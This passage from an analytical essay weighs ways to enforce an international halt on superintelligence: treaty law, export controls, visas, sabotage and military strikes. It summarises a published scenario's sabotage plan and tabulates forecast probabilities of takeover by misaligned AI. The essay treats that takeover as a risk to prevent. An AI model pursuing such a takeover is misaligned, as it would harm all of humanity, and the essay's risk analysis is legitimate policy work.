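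Scher and colleagues acknowledge that similar agreements usually leave the use of force unstated. They spell it out because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can also limit abuse. The precedents they cite include attacks on two countries without nuclear weapons, Iran and Iraq. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed many Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and air strikes hit Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors.

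### If talks fail before anyone signs

Without a treaty, Article XII gives nobody any authority. Its most useful provision for a government considering a strike is the other members' promise not to retaliate, which no one would have made. The draft also cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack. Governments have long disputed whether it allows pre-emptive force, and training an AI model is not an attack in any ordinary sense.

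The Security Council can authorise force against a wider range of threats, but each of its five permanent members has a veto. If the United States and China agreed on a halt, they could seek the Council's backing against a third country. If their talks failed, either could veto action against itself.

Signing would slightly change a state's legal position, even before ratification. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. A state that left the talks without signing would not have this duty.

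A government would still control its exports, markets, borders, spies and armed forces. The table shows how it could use them and how that would probably affect talks.

| Step | What one country needs | Probable effect on reopening talks |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | A willing counterpart | Keeps them possible |
| Chip export controls | Its own law, and the cooperation of other suppliers | Small at present levels; it can offer to lift them |
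| Sanctions and asset freezes | Its own law; they work better with allies | Harmful at first, since the rival may retaliate, but reversible |
| Visa bans | Its own law | Small, though they cut contact between researchers |
| Appeal to the Security Council | A complaint; any permanent member can veto the response | Small, unless the accusation is false |
| Sabotage | Capable intelligence services | Severe if the rival finds out |
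| Military strikes | Forces able to reach the sites | Probably ends them for years |

Export controls are the strongest peaceful step. In an essay on American leadership in AI, Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, calls the controls "incredibly successful" at holding those developers back. The controls have not prevented talks, since Trump and Xi still met after Washington tightened them just before the Shenzhen summit.

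No country can use them entirely alone, however. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American rules that apply outside the United States drew Japan and the Netherlands into the contest against their will, and both still object to parts of the rules. Washington has also given its allies new grounds for complaint. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that the White House was restricting European access to the most advanced American models only a week after the EU and several European governments had joined its effort to secure AI supply chains.

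A government could make its chip controls more useful in negotiations by stating the exact conditions for lifting them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that states could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. The paper treats access to chips mainly as a reason to join this system. It also suggests that the United States and its allies could jointly carry out the largest training runs, which a halt would forbid. A country that had already halted could adopt the certification rule without the joint project and offer chips to any country that accepted the same limits. The offer would become less useful to China as its own chip industry improved.

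Visa bans could even help the rival by keeping its researchers at home. Offering visas would probably slow its work more. In 1992 the US Congress made up to 750 visas available to scientists from the former Soviet Union with expertise in weapons and other high technology. From 1994 an international centre paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful research. A country that had halted could not offer foreign AI researchers frontier work, so it would need a similar programme. As both drafts propose, it could also give asylum to whistleblowers, who might supply evidence that its spies could not.

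Sabotage would make any later treaty harder to verify. If a government suspected sabotage, it would hide its data centres and restrict access to them, and the treaty would depend on inspectors finding and entering those sites.

### Plan B: slowing China without its consent

The AI Futures Project has described where a campaign of sabotage might lead, in a part of its scenario that it calls Plan B. It labels this part "Fight China" in the web version and "Sabotage" in the PDF. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a consultant's guide produced with the help of AI and checked by a person, quotes and summarises it.

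In Plan B, an American president announces a coalition whose members will get access to frontier AI, and says that nations that refuse to join "will become our adversaries". The government merges the staff, computing power and algorithms of the main American companies into one project under the president's control. Other countries ask how they can check that the United States is keeping to its own rules, but Washington will not let foreign inspectors into its data centres. The two sides move from cyberattacks to physical sabotage, each afraid that the other will reach superintelligence first. By 2031, advisers are pressing the president to choose between handing control to AI systems and escalating towards war.

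Under Plan B, the United States keeps developing AI, so the plan does not enforce a halt. The sabotage is meant to widen the American lead so that the project can spend the extra time on safety. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, has estimated how Plan B would compare with the alternatives if the United States tried each from early 2029.

| Plan | Time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over | Chance of avoiding takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that it happens (range across five authors) |
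|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A: verified US–China slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| Plan B: sabotage | About 2 years with cyberattacks, 3 with physical attacks | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| Plan C+: domestic regulation and measures such as export controls, without sabotage | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

By these figures, sabotage makes avoiding a takeover only five percentage points more likely than domestic regulation does, and it does not improve the chance of a great future. Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers, and a five-point gap is too small to rely on. Even if the gap is real, it would need to be much larger to justify the risk of war.

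The scenario expresses "complicated feelings" about Plan B. The plan might buy more time than a company-led pause if the government carried it out well, but even then the scenario calls it "significantly worse than Plan A or Plan S" (Plan S is a complete shutdown). It also raises the concern that a government would carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

In August 2026 the group proposed a different way to slow China without its agreement. It suggested that the United States might regulate its own companies first and then try to extend the limits internationally. Slower American progress would also slow the Chinese companies that learn from it. Phased plans follow a similar sequence, but the group's options include a temporary pause and caps on the AI that companies use for research, not a permanent ban.

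### Whether outsiders would believe a threat

Enforcement is meant to make joining safer as well as to punish refusal. A government that gives up its own work on superintelligence needs to know that no outsider will overtake it, and an outsider that expects others to stop it has less to gain from continuing. The threat of enforcement has these effects only if members and outsiders believe it.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that few threats would be necessary because leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill everyone would join and enforce a treaty to save their own lives. It compares them with North Korea's leaders, who broke international rules to build nuclear weapons but have not used them because they know that nobody would win a nuclear war. A leader who thought superintelligence had a 95% chance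 of bringing great power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might still gamble. According to the page, even that leader would probably not risk it if the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and Britain all made it clear that they would defend themselves against any attempt to build superintelligence.

The argument is fairly strong when a small country faces such a coalition. It is much weaker if the talks fail because China or the United States refuses, since the coalition would then lack one of the members that make it intimidating and would have to intimidate a country with nuclear weapons.

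A threat to bomb a nuclear power's data centres is hard to believe because the country making it would risk nuclear war. A simple comparison, again with assumed numbers, shows when the strike would be the lesser danger. Let p be the chance that the rival's project ends in catastrophe and s the chance that a strike prevents it. Let w be the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war, and k the harm of that war as a fraction of the harm from the catastrophe. Counting only these two dangers, the strike is the lesser one if

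w < sp / k.

Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of stopping the project, and a war would be half as bad as the catastrophe the strike is meant to prevent. A leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% should then strike only if the risk of war is below 5%, while one who puts it at 95% should strike at almost any risk of war. If the strike has only a 20% chance of stopping the project and war is still half as bad, a leader who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% should accept a risk of war of no more than 4%.

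A rival will believe the threat if it thinks the government making it is afraid of superintelligence. A government that is building its own can hardly demonstrate that fear, which is a weakness of Plan B. A government can offer much better evidence if it has stopped its own companies from building superintelligence and let foreign inspectors confirm that they stopped.

The comparison leaves out another motive for striking, the fear of losing the race. A government could have that fear even if it thought superintelligence was perfectly safe, and its rival could not easily tell whether a threat came from that fear or from concern about safety. If the country that halted made the threat while it was ahead, it would seem to be protecting its lead, much as Friedman expects Beijing to read a deal that preserved an American advantage as containment. If it waited until the rival had overtaken it,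 it would seem to be trying to hold the new leader back. Its chip stockpile would add to the suspicion, since it could strike and then resume its own training.

The country could reduce that suspicion by accepting the rules it wanted to impose, including foreign inspection of its own chips. It could also promise to follow Article XII's limits on the use of force and to publish its conditions for stopping. But the council proposed in the drafts would not exist to judge whether it had kept those promises, which is a good reason to settle the rules on enforcement before anyone needs them.

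Plan A tries to make the threat easier to carry out by making the targets machines in a third country instead of cities at home. Under what it calls mutually assured compute destruction, China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy them to prevent their capture. The roles would be reversed in Mongolia.

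Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* doubts that data centres could be destroyed fast enough. A country that broke the deal could secretly disable any shut-off devices beforehand, then disrupt enemy military operations and fly in troops to defend its data centres. A delay of days could be fatal. The essay suggests keeping each country's forces away from its own data centres and from the countries that host them. All of this would require the agreement that the countries had failed to reach. Without it, both countries' largest data centres would probably be at home, where an attack is most likely to lead to war.

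### The 2025 strikes on Iran

The web page cites the American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcing a ban. Israel had begun bombing Iranian nuclear sites nine days earlier. The strikes show that governments will use limited force against a dangerous technology without Security Council approval. A ceasefire followed within days, so such a strike does not always start a long war.

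The strikes on Iran are little guide to what would happen with a nuclear-armed rival, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The strikes also did not settle the dispute, and the United States launched a war against Iran the following year.

The strikes on Iran also damaged the alternatives to force, negotiation and inspection. Israel attacked two days before American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet for a sixth round of talks, which never took place. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, whose inspectors could no longer confirm where the country's highly enriched uranium was. In Iraq in 1998, inspectors left just before the bombing and did not return for almost four years. A government that bombed a rival's data centres should expect to lose whatever access it had to the rival's other sites.

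A strike on a rival's AI programme would also leave much of it intact. The rival would have to rebuild its data centres, but it could keep copies of its trained models elsewhere, and its researchers would still know how to make better ones.

In a closer precedent, the United States decided not to strike. In 1963 the Kennedy administration, worried that China would soon have a nuclear bomb, sounded out Moscow about acting together to prevent it. Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked unilateral attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.
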